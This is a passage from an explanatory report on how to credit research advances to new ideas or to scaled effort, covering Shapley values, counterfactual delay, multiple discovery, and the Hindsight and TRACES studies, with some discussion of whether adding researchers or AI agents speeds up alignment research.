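# Methods for attributing research advances to ideas or to scaled effort

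## What does it mean to credit an advance to an idea or to effort?

Attributing a research advance means working out how much of it came from a new idea and how much from the labor, money and equipment put behind it. Historians of science ask this about discoveries, economists ask it about growth, and machine learning researchers ask it about their own models, which have improved partly because people found better methods and partly because companies paid for far more computation. These groups use quite different methods. Some rely on judgments about what would have happened otherwise, and others on publication records, surveys, cost figures or controlled experiments.

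At one extreme, a field has all the equipment it needs but makes no progress until somebody thinks of the right thing to try. At the other, everyone knows what to try but nobody can afford it. Most advances fall somewhere in between, where neither the idea nor the spending would have achieved much without the other.

In this report, an advance is a research result that later work relies on, together with the demonstration that it works. An idea is the piece of information that is enough for a competent researcher to know what to try. Effort is the labor, money, data and computing power that people put into finding, building and testing. Compute, one component of effort, is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

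Consider training a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. The idea fits in that sentence. The effort includes paying people to make the comparisons, writing the software, and running the training, including the runs that failed. The advance includes both the idea and the effort, and it did not exist until somebody had shown that the trained model behaved better.

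Under these definitions, every advance involves some effort, because demonstrating it takes resources. Effort can also produce ideas. A team that runs four hundred experiments and notices one odd result has used compute and salaries to obtain new information. So a field that lacks the ideas it needs may still benefit from money, if the money is spent on searching for them.

### Why the answer matters for alignment

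If alignment progress is limited mainly by labor, then hiring more researchers should speed it up, and so should running large numbers of AI agents that do research on their own. If it is limited by rare insights, neither may help much. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith set out the hopeful case for automation. Learning to build very capable AI safely may take a huge amount of work in a short time, human researchers are slow and scarce, and AI systems as good as the best human experts could do the same work much faster. But he also listed the possibility that no amount of expert-level research would be enough. He added that some research is harder to check. People can judge some research by whether a number goes up and some by whether experiments fit a hypothesis, but for conceptual research they can do little except think about whether it is right. Extra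 labor helps less when nobody can tell good results from bad ones.

The best-known argument that extra researchers would not help much comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. In 2023 he wrote that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", by which he meant that quadrupling a team of highly skilled people lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. He observed that each new person with the drive to lead research pursued a new direction. He named five such people, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and judged that none of them sped up any of the others much. He thought good support staff and one or two like-minded colleagues might double a leader's pace, but not increase it much further. He had also tried and failed to get several leaders to work in the same direction.

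Soares didn't blame anyone for this. There are a great many possible approaches, few people have an intuition that can guide them through these, and each new intuition is likely to lead somewhere else. In what he called a crappy toy model, every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years of study. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader began, no matter how many others join.

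The best reply is to accept the observation but treat the time each approach takes as random, since nobody knows it in advance. Suppose that each approach takes 30 years on average and has the same chance of succeeding every year, independently of the others. With *n* approaches under way, the first success then comes after 30/*n* years on average. Ten leaders who ignore each other would finish in 3 years on average, the same as if their efforts had stacked perfectly. On this view, scattered researchers are searching in parallel, which works fine.

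The reply does show that scattering is no evidence against the value of more people, but it depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that an approach is as likely to succeed in its first year as in its twentieth. Suppose instead that every approach needs 20 years of groundwork and then has a constant yearly chance of success, which adds 10 years on average. One leader would still take 30 years on average, but ten would take 21, and a hundred would take a little over 20. The second assumption is that the approaches succeed or fail independently. If they are all stuck because they lack the same concept, a hundred approaches are worth roughly one. Soares himself granted that real paths differ in length and that new people help at least a little. The disagreement is therefore about how long the shortest workable path is and how much the paths' obstacles overlap, and five researchers known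 for having their own programs are a poor sample for estimating either.

Soares illustrated the same worry with numbers in an earlier post, *A note about differential technological development*. He supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year chunks that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 come in four chunks that each take 25 years, no matter who helps. On these numbers, a field of 20 people would need 50 years. A field of 40 would need 25, since 4 people could work on the long chunks while the other 36 completed the 900 person-years. A field of 80 or even 8,000 would also need 25 years, because adding people doesn't shorten the long chunks.

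Soares put theoretical work and work that depends on finding the right concepts among the long chunks. His clearest example of divisible work was many people using good tools for looking inside an AI system to study how it thinks. Some readers objected that all his examples of indivisible work came from mathematics and theory, while engineering divides easily, as wartime technology programs suggest. The reply was that alignment was not yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that many engineers could work on it in parallel once someone supplied the framework. This is a substantial concession, because it means the value of labor depends on the stage a field has reached, which can change.

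### Three questions that people often confuse

Someone who says that an advance "came from" an idea or from effort may have any of these questions in mind:

- Would the advance have failed without the idea?
- Would it have failed without the effort?
- What would one more unit of either add now?

Very often, an advance would have failed without the idea and would also have failed without the effort. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses a light switch to explain how both can be true. Flipping the switch turns on the light, but only if the building has power, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. People call the switch the cause because the other conditions are usually already in place, and they notice the bulb only when it burns out. People tend to explain research advances in the same way, by crediting whatever came last. The method looks like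 the cause if someone found it after computers had become powerful enough to use it, while the computers look like the cause if the method had already been published in an old paper.

Rothman and Greenland define a cause of a disease event as something without which the event would not have happened at all, or would have happened only later. The second possibility is important for research because most advances would eventually have come without a particular person's idea. It therefore makes sense to ask how much later they would have come, which is called the counterfactual delay.

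The question about the next unit differs from the others because it concerns a small change in the future, while they concern the complete removal of something in the past. If a field of 40 people had just finished Soares's 1,000 person-years of work, a historian could truthfully report that 90% of the labor was divisible and that the work would have failed without it. But a funder would be wrong to conclude that a forty-first person would have helped, because that person would have saved no time.

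Real fields raise the same difficulty. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) starts from the difference between goods and ideas. A factory with twice the inputs can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams may do the same work, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. Adding researchers speeds up progress only to the extent that the research can be split into different useful tasks and the results combined. Trammell argues that this limits how many researchers a field can use at any given time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

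Trammell models research as limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of coordinating them. He guesses that in the past researchers have usbeen scarcer. If so, nearly all the historical data on the effect of adding researchers come from conditions in which researchers were scarce. We can therefore learn little from these data about a laboratory that can suddenly run a million AI researchers. Trammell says the effect of adding researchers when they are not scarce has barely been studied, and suggests measuring it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time.

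### Why complements have no separate shares

Even for a past advance, credit is hard to divide between idea and effort when they are complements, meaning that each raises the value of the other.

Suppose output equals the quality of the idea multiplied by the amount of effort. Quality and effort both start at 1, so output is 1. Then someone finds an idea of quality 2 and effort rises to 3, so output rises to 6. The difficulty is deciding how much of the gain of 5 to credit to the idea.

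Removing the new idea while keeping the extra effort lowers output from 6 to 3, a loss of 3. Removing the extra effort while keeping the idea lowers output from 6 to 2, a loss of 4. These losses add up to 7, which is more than the total gain of 5. Another method is to add each factor alone to the original starting point. The new idea alone would have raised output by 1 and the extra effort alone by 2, which leaves 2 units of the gain unexplained. Those 2 units exist only because the better idea and the larger effort were combined, so the removal method counts them twice and the addition method leaves them out.

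Epidemiologists constantly find that the shares of a disease attributed to different causes add up to more than 100%. Rothman and Greenland give made-up rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among drinkers, 4 among smokers, and 12 among people who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of its cases. Without alcohol, the rate would fall from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. These shares add up to more than 100% because many of the cases needed both causes and are counted under each. With more causes, the total has no upper limit.

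The same article describes a mistake about cancer that people still make about research. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures cause as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and replied that much less than 40% remained. This subtraction is wrong because one case can have several causes. For the same reason, it is wrong to work out how much of a field's progress needed more compute and credit only the remainder to ideas.

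In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) made the classic argument that when causes interact to produce a single event, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event". If two men lay bricks for a wall, counting bricks measures what each contributed. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin was arguing against the claim that genes explain a certain percentage of a human trait and environment the rest.

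Scientists got around this by asking how much of the *variation* in height across a population goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of one person's height comes from genes. Lewontin spent most of his paper on this technique, called analysis of variance. It gives percentages, but they describe the particular population as much as the causes. Rothman and Greenland retell a standard illustration in which two farmers observe the same trait correctly but attribute it to different causes. The trait, yellow shanks, develops in certain fowl when they eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees the trait in only one of them, and calls it genetic. The other owns only the susceptible strain, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and calls the trait dietary.

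The multiplication example behaves this way. If half of a large set of projects use the old idea and half use the new one, and effort is 1 or 3 equally often within each half, analysis of variance assigns 29% of the variation in output to ideas, 64% to effort and 7% to their interaction. If nine projects in ten have effort of 3 and nothing else changes, the share assigned to ideas rises to 69% and the share assigned to effort falls to 28%. Output is still quality times effort, but most projects are now well funded, so effort varies less from project to project. A study of today's large AI laboratories might well find that ideas distinguish the successful ones from the rest, possibly because every laboratory in the sample already has enormous compute.

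Lewontin also warned against using such percentages to predict the effect of a change. In the evenly mixed set of projects, the variance of output is 3.5. Giving every project the new idea removes the differences in ideas but raises the variance to 4, because the better idea makes differences in effort matter more. Lewontin concluded that the technique describes one population at one time and does not predict the result of an intervention. Research funders need to predict the results of interventions.

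The philosopher Elliott Sober addresses this problem in a 1988 article, *Apportioning Causal Responsibility*, by contrasting physics with biology. When gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, Newtonian mechanics gives the acceleration that each would produce alone, and the two accelerations add, so it is clear how much each force contributed to the particle's motion. Biology has no comparable rule for genes and environment, since a genome without an environment produces no plant at all. One can still ask whether genetic or environmental differences matter more in explaining why one plant is taller than others, but the answer depends on which plants are compared. Ideas and effort look much more like genes and environment than like forces, because an idea that nobody works on produces no part of an advance.

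### Rules for dividing the credit anyway

People sometimes have to divide credit for a joint result, to share a prize or to summarize a decade of progress in one line. The rules for doing this give different answers.

The Shapley value is the most principled of the methods for splitting credit. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for games in which players gain by cooperating. It averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could arrive. An idea and effort can arrive in only two orders. The idea adds 1 if it arrives first and 3 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 2. Effort adds 2 if it arrives first and 4 if it arrives second, so its value is 3. The two values sum to 5, which is the whole gain.

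For any number of players *n*, the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the formula

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that contains player *i*, |*S*| is the size of the group, and *v*(*S*) is what the group can achieve by itself. The second bracket is what the player adds to the group, and the first is the share of arrival orders in which the player completes exactly that group. The formula is the only one that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, with nothing for a player who never adds anything. Relabeling the players must not change what each position receives. And if two games are added together, each player's shares must add too.

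The uniqueness of the Shapley value can mislead, because it depends on accepting certain conditions and choosing the players and the measure of output, and the mathematics doesn't settle any of these choices. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) calls it "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". That is reasonable to want before a game, but it is not obviously a measure of who caused what. Averaging over orders also gives equal weight to orders that could not have happened. If nobody would have paid for the effort before seeing the idea, effort could not have come first, yet that order gets half the weight in the average.

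The credit an idea receives also depends on the choice of players. If effort is split into labor, which rises from 1 to 1.5, and compute, which rises from 1 to 2, their product still rises to 3 and total output still rises to 6. But the idea's Shapley value drops from 2 to about 1.92, even though the idea is the same.

Credit can also be divided using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 6 is the logarithm of 2 plus the logarithm of 3, so if an idea contributes a factor of 2 to a sixfold gain and effort contributes a factor of 3, the idea gets 39% of the credit and effort gets 61%. Splitting effort into labor and compute doesn't change the idea's share. Economists use much the same method to divide a country's growth rate between inputs and technology.

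| Rule | Idea | Effort | Total | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one, keep the other | 3 | 4 | 7 | The other would have been there anyway |
| Add one to the starting point | 1 | 2 | 3 | The other would never have come |
| Shapley value | 2 | 3 | 5 | Both orders of arrival deserve equal weight |
| Logarithms | 39% | 61% | 100% | Output is a product, and equal ratios are equal gains |

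Shapley values of 2 and 3 amount to 40% and 60%, which is close to the split the logarithmic rule gives. The two rules nearly agree here only because the numbers are small. If effort multiplied output by 100 instead of 3, the idea would get about 25% under the Shapley rule and 13% under the logarithmic rule. Applying the Shapley rule to the logarithm of output gives exactly the logarithmic shares, so the two rules differ only over whether going from 1 to 2 is as big a step as going from 3 to 6. It probably is for a quantity that grows by percentages, like the speed of a chip, but it is not for lives saved or dollars earned.

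Logarithms and the Shapley value differ completely when the starting point is zero. Suppose the old method did not work at any level of effort, and the new idea did nothing without the extra effort. Logarithms then give no answer, since zero has no logarithm. The Shapley value gives half the credit to the idea and half to the effort, whether the idea was brilliant and needed only a weekend of testing or was obvious and cost a billion dollars to carry out. Advances that either work or don't are close to this case, and an even split carries no information about them.

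None of the rules is uniquely right, because each makes a different comparison. A laboratory that wants to know what it would lose if a key researcher left should look at the loss from removal, even though such losses add up to more than the total. Two partners dividing a profit need shares that sum to the profit, and the Shapley value is a fair way to get them. Logarithms suit comparisons of long periods of steady growth. People go wrong when they use a number calculated for one of these purposes to argue about another.

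Above all, the shares do not show where to spend the next dollar. In the example, every rule credits effort with more than the idea. But with quality at 2 and effort at 3, one more unit of effort adds 2 to output, while one more unit of quality adds 3. The better purchase also depends on prices. If the money that buys one unit of effort would buy only a tenth of a unit of quality, spending it on effort adds 2 to output and spending it on quality adds 0.3. If the laboratory is already at Trammell's ceiling and cannot use a fourth unit of effort, more effort adds nothing, and improving the idea is the better purchase at any price.

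The example also assumes that without the new idea of quality 2, everyone would have kept using the old one of quality 1. If a rival group was about to publish an idea of quality 1.8, losing the original would have reduced output by only 0.6, not 3. The quality of the replacement can't be calculated from the example, so researchers have tried several ways to estimate it and the other missing quantities. Historians judge whether someone else would have made the advance and how soon, often by looking for cases in which two groups made it independently. Analysts of papers, patents and citations trace what an advance drew on and how long its idea lay unused. Surveys collect researchers' opinions about what caused progress in their field. Cost studies compare the cost of repeating a result, once its idea is public, with the cost of getting it the first time. Controlled experiments vary the method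 and the compute separately and measure what each combination produces. They come closest to observing all four outputs, 1, 2, 3 and 6, instead of just the first and the last.

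## Would someone else have made the advance, and how soon?

Counterfactual delay measures credit for an advance as the time until someone else would have made it. If a rival would have published the same result six months later, the first person to publish gets six months of credit, however brilliant the work was. The credit would be forty years if nobody else would have reached the result before then.

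Measuring a contribution by how long the advance would have been delayed without it avoids the problem with complements, since nobody has to divide a total into shares. But the delays can't simply be added together. Suppose two groups are about to finish the same project and no third group is close. Removing either one would delay the result by a few weeks, while removing both might delay it by twenty years. The importance of a delay also depends on how much other work has to wait for the advance. If nobody was going to use it for a decade, a two-year delay may have no effect.

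Any estimate of whether and how soon someone else would have made an advance depends on imagining a history that didn't happen. The most direct evidence about that history comes from cases in which someone else did make the same advance.

### The case for inevitability

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list included calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). The usual explanation is that discoveries build on existing knowledge and tools. Once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was likely to put an engine in a boat. Need alone was not enough, since people wanted to prevent infant deaths long before they knew how.

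In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton called discoveries made independently by more than one person or group "multiples" and those made by only one "singletons". He had proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including the apparent singletons (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog). One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unknown at his death that other people later made independently.

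Merton's own later paper contains the best reply. Historians looking back at a multiple see who succeeded, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed. Two successes might have come from three attempts or from three hundred. So a multiple shows that the discovery was likely given the number of people then searching, and that number can change. Merton worried that funders would see duplicated work as waste and support only one team per problem. He thought this might be reasonable for routine problems, but warned that for basic ones it could make a discovery far from inevitable, at least for a time.

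Another reply is that multiple discoveries may not be fully independent. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) points out that researchers who never communicate may still have read the same papers and learned the same assumptions, so their agreement can't show that every possible science would have arrived at the same result. This is often harmless when estimating a delay, because the imagined history removes one researcher and leaves everything else in place. It matters when both discoverers relied on what is being removed. David Hilbert reached the equations of general relativity within days of Albert Einstein in 1915, but he was building on Einstein's work of the preceding years, including the proposal that gravity is a curvature of spacetime. The equations would have come almost on time if Einstein had stopped work in the autumn of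 1915, but they might have come decades later if he had stopped in 1906.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as the same discovery, because almost any discovery can be credited to several people if it is described vaguely enough. Ogburn and Thomas left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution differed too much from William Harvey's. Yet they kept the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace's version was more detailed than Kant's. They also listed Samuel Langley alongside the Wright brothers as a claimant to the flying machine. Langley's unpiloted models flew, but his piloted aircraft crashed on both attempts in 1903. He had much the same idea as the Wrights but never showed that it worked with a pilot, so he did not make the same advance. Narrowing the description from "a flying machine" to "a powered aircraft that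 a pilot can control" leaves far fewer inventors.

### A model of the wait

Even a perfect match shows only that someone else could make the advance. A simple model gives an idea of how soon.

Suppose *n* groups are looking for the same idea, and each has a constant chance *r* of finding it per year, independently of the others. Together they find it after 1/(*nr*) years on average, by the same reasoning that gave 30/*n* years for Soares's independent research leaders. Now suppose the group that succeeded had never existed. The other *n* − 1 groups would still have been searching on the day of the discovery, and their expected further wait is

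1 / ((*n* − 1)*r*).

If *r* = 0.05, a group working alone needs 20 years on average. Removing the successful group leaves an expected wait of 2.2 years if ten groups were searching, and 20 years if two were.

A funder deciding whether to pay for another group needs a different number, the average time that group would save. Ten groups take 2 years on average and nine take 2.2, so the tenth saves about 0.2 years. It has a one in ten chance of succeeding first, and saves 2.2 years if it does. A second group saves far more, cutting the expected time from 20 years to 10. People who award prizes look at how much longer the advance would have taken without the winner, which is 2.2 years with ten groups. Anyone who uses that figure to decide how many groups to fund in a crowded field will greatly overestimate the value of one more.

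The groups can also differ in ability. Merton argued that multiples do not make great scientists dispensable, because a genius can do what would otherwise take a considerable number of less talented people. In the model, a person with a rate of 0.5 is as productive as ten ordinary groups combined. If that person competes with two ordinary groups, the idea takes 1.7 years on average, compared with 10 years if the two groups work alone. The genius therefore saves more than eight years, even though someone else would eventually have found the idea.

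The model's weakness is that nobody knows the rates. Sometimes a second person makes the same discovery, and the time between the two gives a clue, but a single gap is weak evidence. If a rival who had heard nothing of the first discovery made it two years later, the usual 90% confidence interval for the average wait runs from about 8 months to 39 years. The recorded gaps are also likely to be too short, because a rival who was five years behind would normally have heard the news and stopped.

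The assumptions that groups succeed at a constant rate and independently of each other are as strong here as they were for Soares's leaders. A new instrument, for example, can bring a whole field close to success, so that several groups succeed soon after it arrives. Removing any one group would then barely delay the advance, but removing the instrument would delay all of them.

A short delay before someone else would have made the advance means that the person was replaceable, but the idea was still necessary, because none of the ten groups could have made the advance without it. In the model, the field got the idea sooner because more groups were looking for it, so the idea was itself a result of effort.

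### Why a singleton proves little

Chance models show that singletons are not evidence that a discovery wouldn't have come anyway, even if multiples are evidence that it would have.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued from the late 1970s that chance could account for much of the pattern of multiples. Imagine many researchers and many possible discoveries, with each researcher having a small, independent chance of making each one. The number of people who make a given discovery then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the average is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* discoverers is e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!. An average of 1 gives these figures:

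| Independent discoverers | Share of possible discoveries | Share of discoveries that anyone makes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | – |
| One | 37% | 58% |
| Two | 18% | 29% |
| Three | 6% | 10% |
| Four or more | 2% | 3% |

So 58% of the discoveries made in the model have only one discoverer, even though every discovery is equally easy. Luck alone determines whether a discovery has one discoverer or three. But the model gives little support to the view that discoveries are inevitable, because 37% of the possible discoveries are not made in the same period.

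Real singletons prove even less, because publication stops the search. In the example of ten groups with *r* = 0.05, if news of a discovery takes six months to reach the rivals, the chance that one of them makes it in that time is 20%. The discovery will therefore look like a singleton 80% of the time, even though a rival would have made it only 2.2 years later on average. With just two groups, the figure is more than 97%, so a singleton hardly helps to tell a field of ten groups from a field of two. Faster communication should also produce more singletons, without making anyone less replaceable.

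Newer evidence suggests that a single average is too simple. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, analyzed more than 40 million journal articles and counted papers as multiples if they independently displaced the same earlier reference, meaning that later authors cited the new work in place of the old. The number of papers per discovery had a long tail, with more very large groups than a Poisson distribution would produce. The paper still concludes that these results support Merton's view that discoveries come from their historical setting more than from individual genius. That conclusion needs some caution, because two papers can replace the same predecessor while containing quite different ideas.

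One would expect a long tail if some discoveries attract many searchers and others very few. In that case, knowing that a discovery is a singleton gives some information about how many people were looking for it. Suppose half of all possible discoveries are neglected, with an average of 0.2 discoverers, and half are popular, with an average of 1.8. Neglected discoveries then make up 18% of the discoveries that anyone makes and 35% of the singletons. Learning that a discovery is a singleton therefore doubles the probability that it was neglected, but it is still more likely to be a popular one.

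### Finding rivals in the records

Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's came from histories of science, which favor famous cases. Researchers can now search for near-simultaneous work systematically.

Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, identified simultaneous discoveries from the way scientists cite papers. An algorithm found pairs of papers that scientists often cited together, then checked whether they consistently cited the two side by side or within the same parentheses. Scientists who cite two papers this way are probably crediting both with the same finding. The search produced 578 simultaneous discoveries in 1,246 papers, and 46% of these had appeared back to back in the same journal. In August 1998, for example, *Cell* printed consecutive papers, one from Boston and one from Dallas, on a protein called BID that carries a cell's death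 signal to its mitochondria.

Bikard and Marx compared how companies use two papers that report the same discovery. Company patents were about 10% less likely to cite a paper from outside a center of commercial research in its field. In the pair on BID, patents cited the Boston paper more often than the Dallas one. A second group may therefore make the same discovery on time without fully replacing the first, because its paper may have less influence. Merton had earlier pointed out that scientists sometimes overlook a published result until somebody finds it again. It can thus take longer for other people to rely on an advance than for someone else to publish it.

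These matched pairs are weak evidence of how common rivals are. Bikard's method can only find pairs in which both papers were published and other authors often cited them together, so it misses obscure papers and every project that a team abandoned after a rival published. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reports that the method identified 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, but warns against concluding that only about 0.03% of papers have an independent double.

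Structural biology offers a better count, because researchers leave records before they publish. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and journals require them to upload each structure to an archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure hidden until about the date of publication, usually two to six months later. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2020) searched the archive for cases in which separate teams had uploaded structures of the same molecule before any of them could see a competitor's result. They found 1,630 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,319 of 64,018 projects, or 5%.

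Without the winning team, the advances in that 5% of projects would probably have been delayed by months, because the losing team had already finished, and 86% of the losers still published. Some of the other 95% may also have had rivals, since the count leaves out, for example, a team that was a year behind and gave up when it saw the winning paper. So 5% is a minimum for the share of projects with a close replacement.

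It is also a minimum for an unusual kind of research. In structural biology, the goal is clear from the start and everyone knows the standard technique, X-ray crystallography, so a competent researcher knows what to try and most of what remains is months or years of work. The races therefore show how soon another team would have supplied the same effort, but give little sense of how soon someone would have thought of a new idea.

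Hill and Stein's results also weaken one argument for treating singletons as hidden multiples. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton took scientists' concern for priority as a sign that someone was usually close behind them. But scientists seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. The 915 structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey estimated, on average, a 25% chance of losing a race between submitting a paper and publishing it, while the rate calculated from the archive was about 3%. If researchers misjudge current rivals this badly in a field with well-defined projects, their memories of who was close to a conceptual breakthrough deserve even less trust.

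### Shannon and the search for irreplaceable discoveries

Some people have tried to list discoveries that nobody else was close to making, the opposite of Ogburn and Thomas's list. They reason that multiples show where science was going anyway, so a researcher who wants to make a difference should learn from the exceptions. Candidates include general relativity, Barbara McClintock's finding that some genetic elements move around the genome, and Claude Shannon's information theory.

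Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published his theory in a 1948 paper. He measured information in bits and worked out how far a message can be compressed. He also proved that a noisy channel has a capacity, and that a suitable code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below it. The strongest argument that the theory would have come much later without him is that this one paper did most of the work of opening up a new field and settling its basic questions, which often takes several people a decade or more.

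Engineers and mathematicians took up Shannon's information theory quickly, which suggests that they were ready for it. Rivals may have been working toward the same results and stopped after reading his. Other people certainly discovered parts of the theory. Ralph Hartley had proposed a logarithmic measure of information in 1928, and Shannon credited Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and H. Sullivan with independently developing formulas similar to his for a channel with white noise. Without Shannon, that formula would have appeared at almost the same time. Nobody seems to have been as close to the general theorem about codes, so without him it could have taken many more years. Information theory is therefore too broad to have a single delay, and the same is probably true of most famous advances.

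The evidence that a discovery was ahead of its time is stronger when it stayed in print for decades while nobody else reached it. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of inheritance in 1865, and they had little influence until three botanists arrived at them again in 1900. He was plainly 35 years ahead, but if those three would have found the laws without him, genetics would have started at about the same time anyway. McClintock's case is partly similar. She made her discovery in the 1940s, most geneticists dismissed it, and molecular biologists confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. Long neglect is good evidence that a discovery was early, but it is also a sign that being early made little difference. When other researchers adopt a discovery at once, it clearly made a difference, but nobody can then observe how long they would have taken to find it themselves.

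To estimate how soon someone else would have made an advance, historians have to judge how close the rivals were, already knowing the answer the rivals were looking for. Hindsight bias can make the remaining steps seem obvious, which is one reason researchers are interested in language models trained only on text from before a discovery.

### Losing scientists and losing buildings

Researchers have occasionally been forced out of a field for reasons unrelated to their research. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost a large part of their staff while others lost nobody, and the bombing was similarly uneven. In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared how research output changed in departments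 with different losses of staff and buildings.

He found that losing 10% of a department's human capital, meaning its scientists and their skills, to dismissals lowered output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run. Losing 10% of its physical capital to bombing lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. Only the damage from dismissals persisted in the long run. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than dismissing others.

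The design is stronger than a historian's guess because whether a department was bombed did not depend on how well its chemists were doing, and the dismissals followed the government's racial and political aims. But the comparison measures what a department lost, not how long advances were delayed in science as a whole. A physicist who left Göttingen for the United States could make the same discovery there. And 10% of the scientists and 10% of the buildings may have cost very different amounts to replace, so the effect sizes alone don't show which was the better investment. The modest effect of losing a laboratory in the 1940s also doesn't show how much a machine learning group would suffer if it lost a tenth of its compute.

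Dismissing a scientist removed his ideas, but also the effort he would have put into running experiments, checking calculations and training students, so the result does not show that ideas mattered more than effort. The loss from dismissing stars was much larger, although a star has no more hours in the day than anyone else. Waldinger attributes this larger loss to stars' key role in attracting other successful scientists, which means that a department that lost one star could end up without the ideas and labor of several people. Separating the effects of ideas and effort would require a department that lost its scientists' working hours but kept receiving their suggestions, perhaps by letter from abroad.

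## What can papers, citations and dates show about where an advance came from?

Project files, papers and patents refer to earlier work, so an analyst can start from a finished advance, trace these references backward, date each step and count the kinds of research the advance drew on. This method involves less speculation than historians' estimates of how long a rival would have taken, which require imagining events that never happened.

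### Two government studies with opposite results

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out what it was getting for its spending on research. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, is the final report on that effort. Teams of the department's scientists and engineers examined 20 recent weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Minuteman missiles, a cargo aircraft, a howitzer, two sea mines and a navigation satellite. They looked for technologies that each system's predecessor had lacked. They then asked the designers where each technology had come from, interviewed the people the designers named, and continued until they reached whoever had started the work.

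The teams counted "events", short periods of work that each began with a new idea and ended with a first test of whether it was feasible. They described 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Sherwin and Isenson, who had overseen and directed the project, reported in a 1967 article in *Science* that a recognized defense need had motivated nearly 95% of the events. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, which is research meant to expand knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

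Preliminary results had circulated since 1966 and caused an argument, because the National Science Foundation funds a great deal of undirected science. The foundation commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers traced five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas to study them). A separate team for each innovation charted the key events, in some cases as far back as the 1850s, and sorted them into non-mission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. About 70% were non-mission research, which the researchers defined as a search for knowledge without special regard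 for its use.

The time window explains part of the difference. The Hindsight teams seldom went back before 1945, although they accepted some science from as early as 1935. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and 70% of the non-mission events had happened by 20 years before it, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If the TRACES teams had ignored everything older than 20 years, they would have kept only 30% of the non-mission events. Non-mission research would then have made up 41% of the remaining events if all the others were recent enough to keep, or 53% if the others had the same spread of ages as the mission-oriented ones. The shorter window would therefore have lowered the non-mission share of events from 70% to about half, which is still far above Hindsight's 0.3%.

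The studies' different categories explain a little more of the gap between their results. Suppose a university physicist studies electrons in crystals out of curiosity, and the Navy pays for the work as part of a program to build better electronics. The TRACES teams classified research by its motive, so they could have called this work non-mission. The Hindsight teams called research directed if it clearly belonged to a larger program run by an agency with a mission, so they would have called it directed. But counting all of Hindsight's science events as undirected would raise the undirected share only from 0.3% to 9%.

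Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what the researchers chose to trace. The Hindsight teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they left out any science that both relied on. For example, Minuteman II needed some 50 technological advances over Minuteman I, and the laws of motion were not among them. The TRACES teams chose things that had not existed before and counted whatever had led to them. Both results could be correct, because Hindsight comes closer to showing what the latest improvement needed, while TRACES comes closer to showing what the whole technology would have failed without.

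### Weaknesses of the two studies

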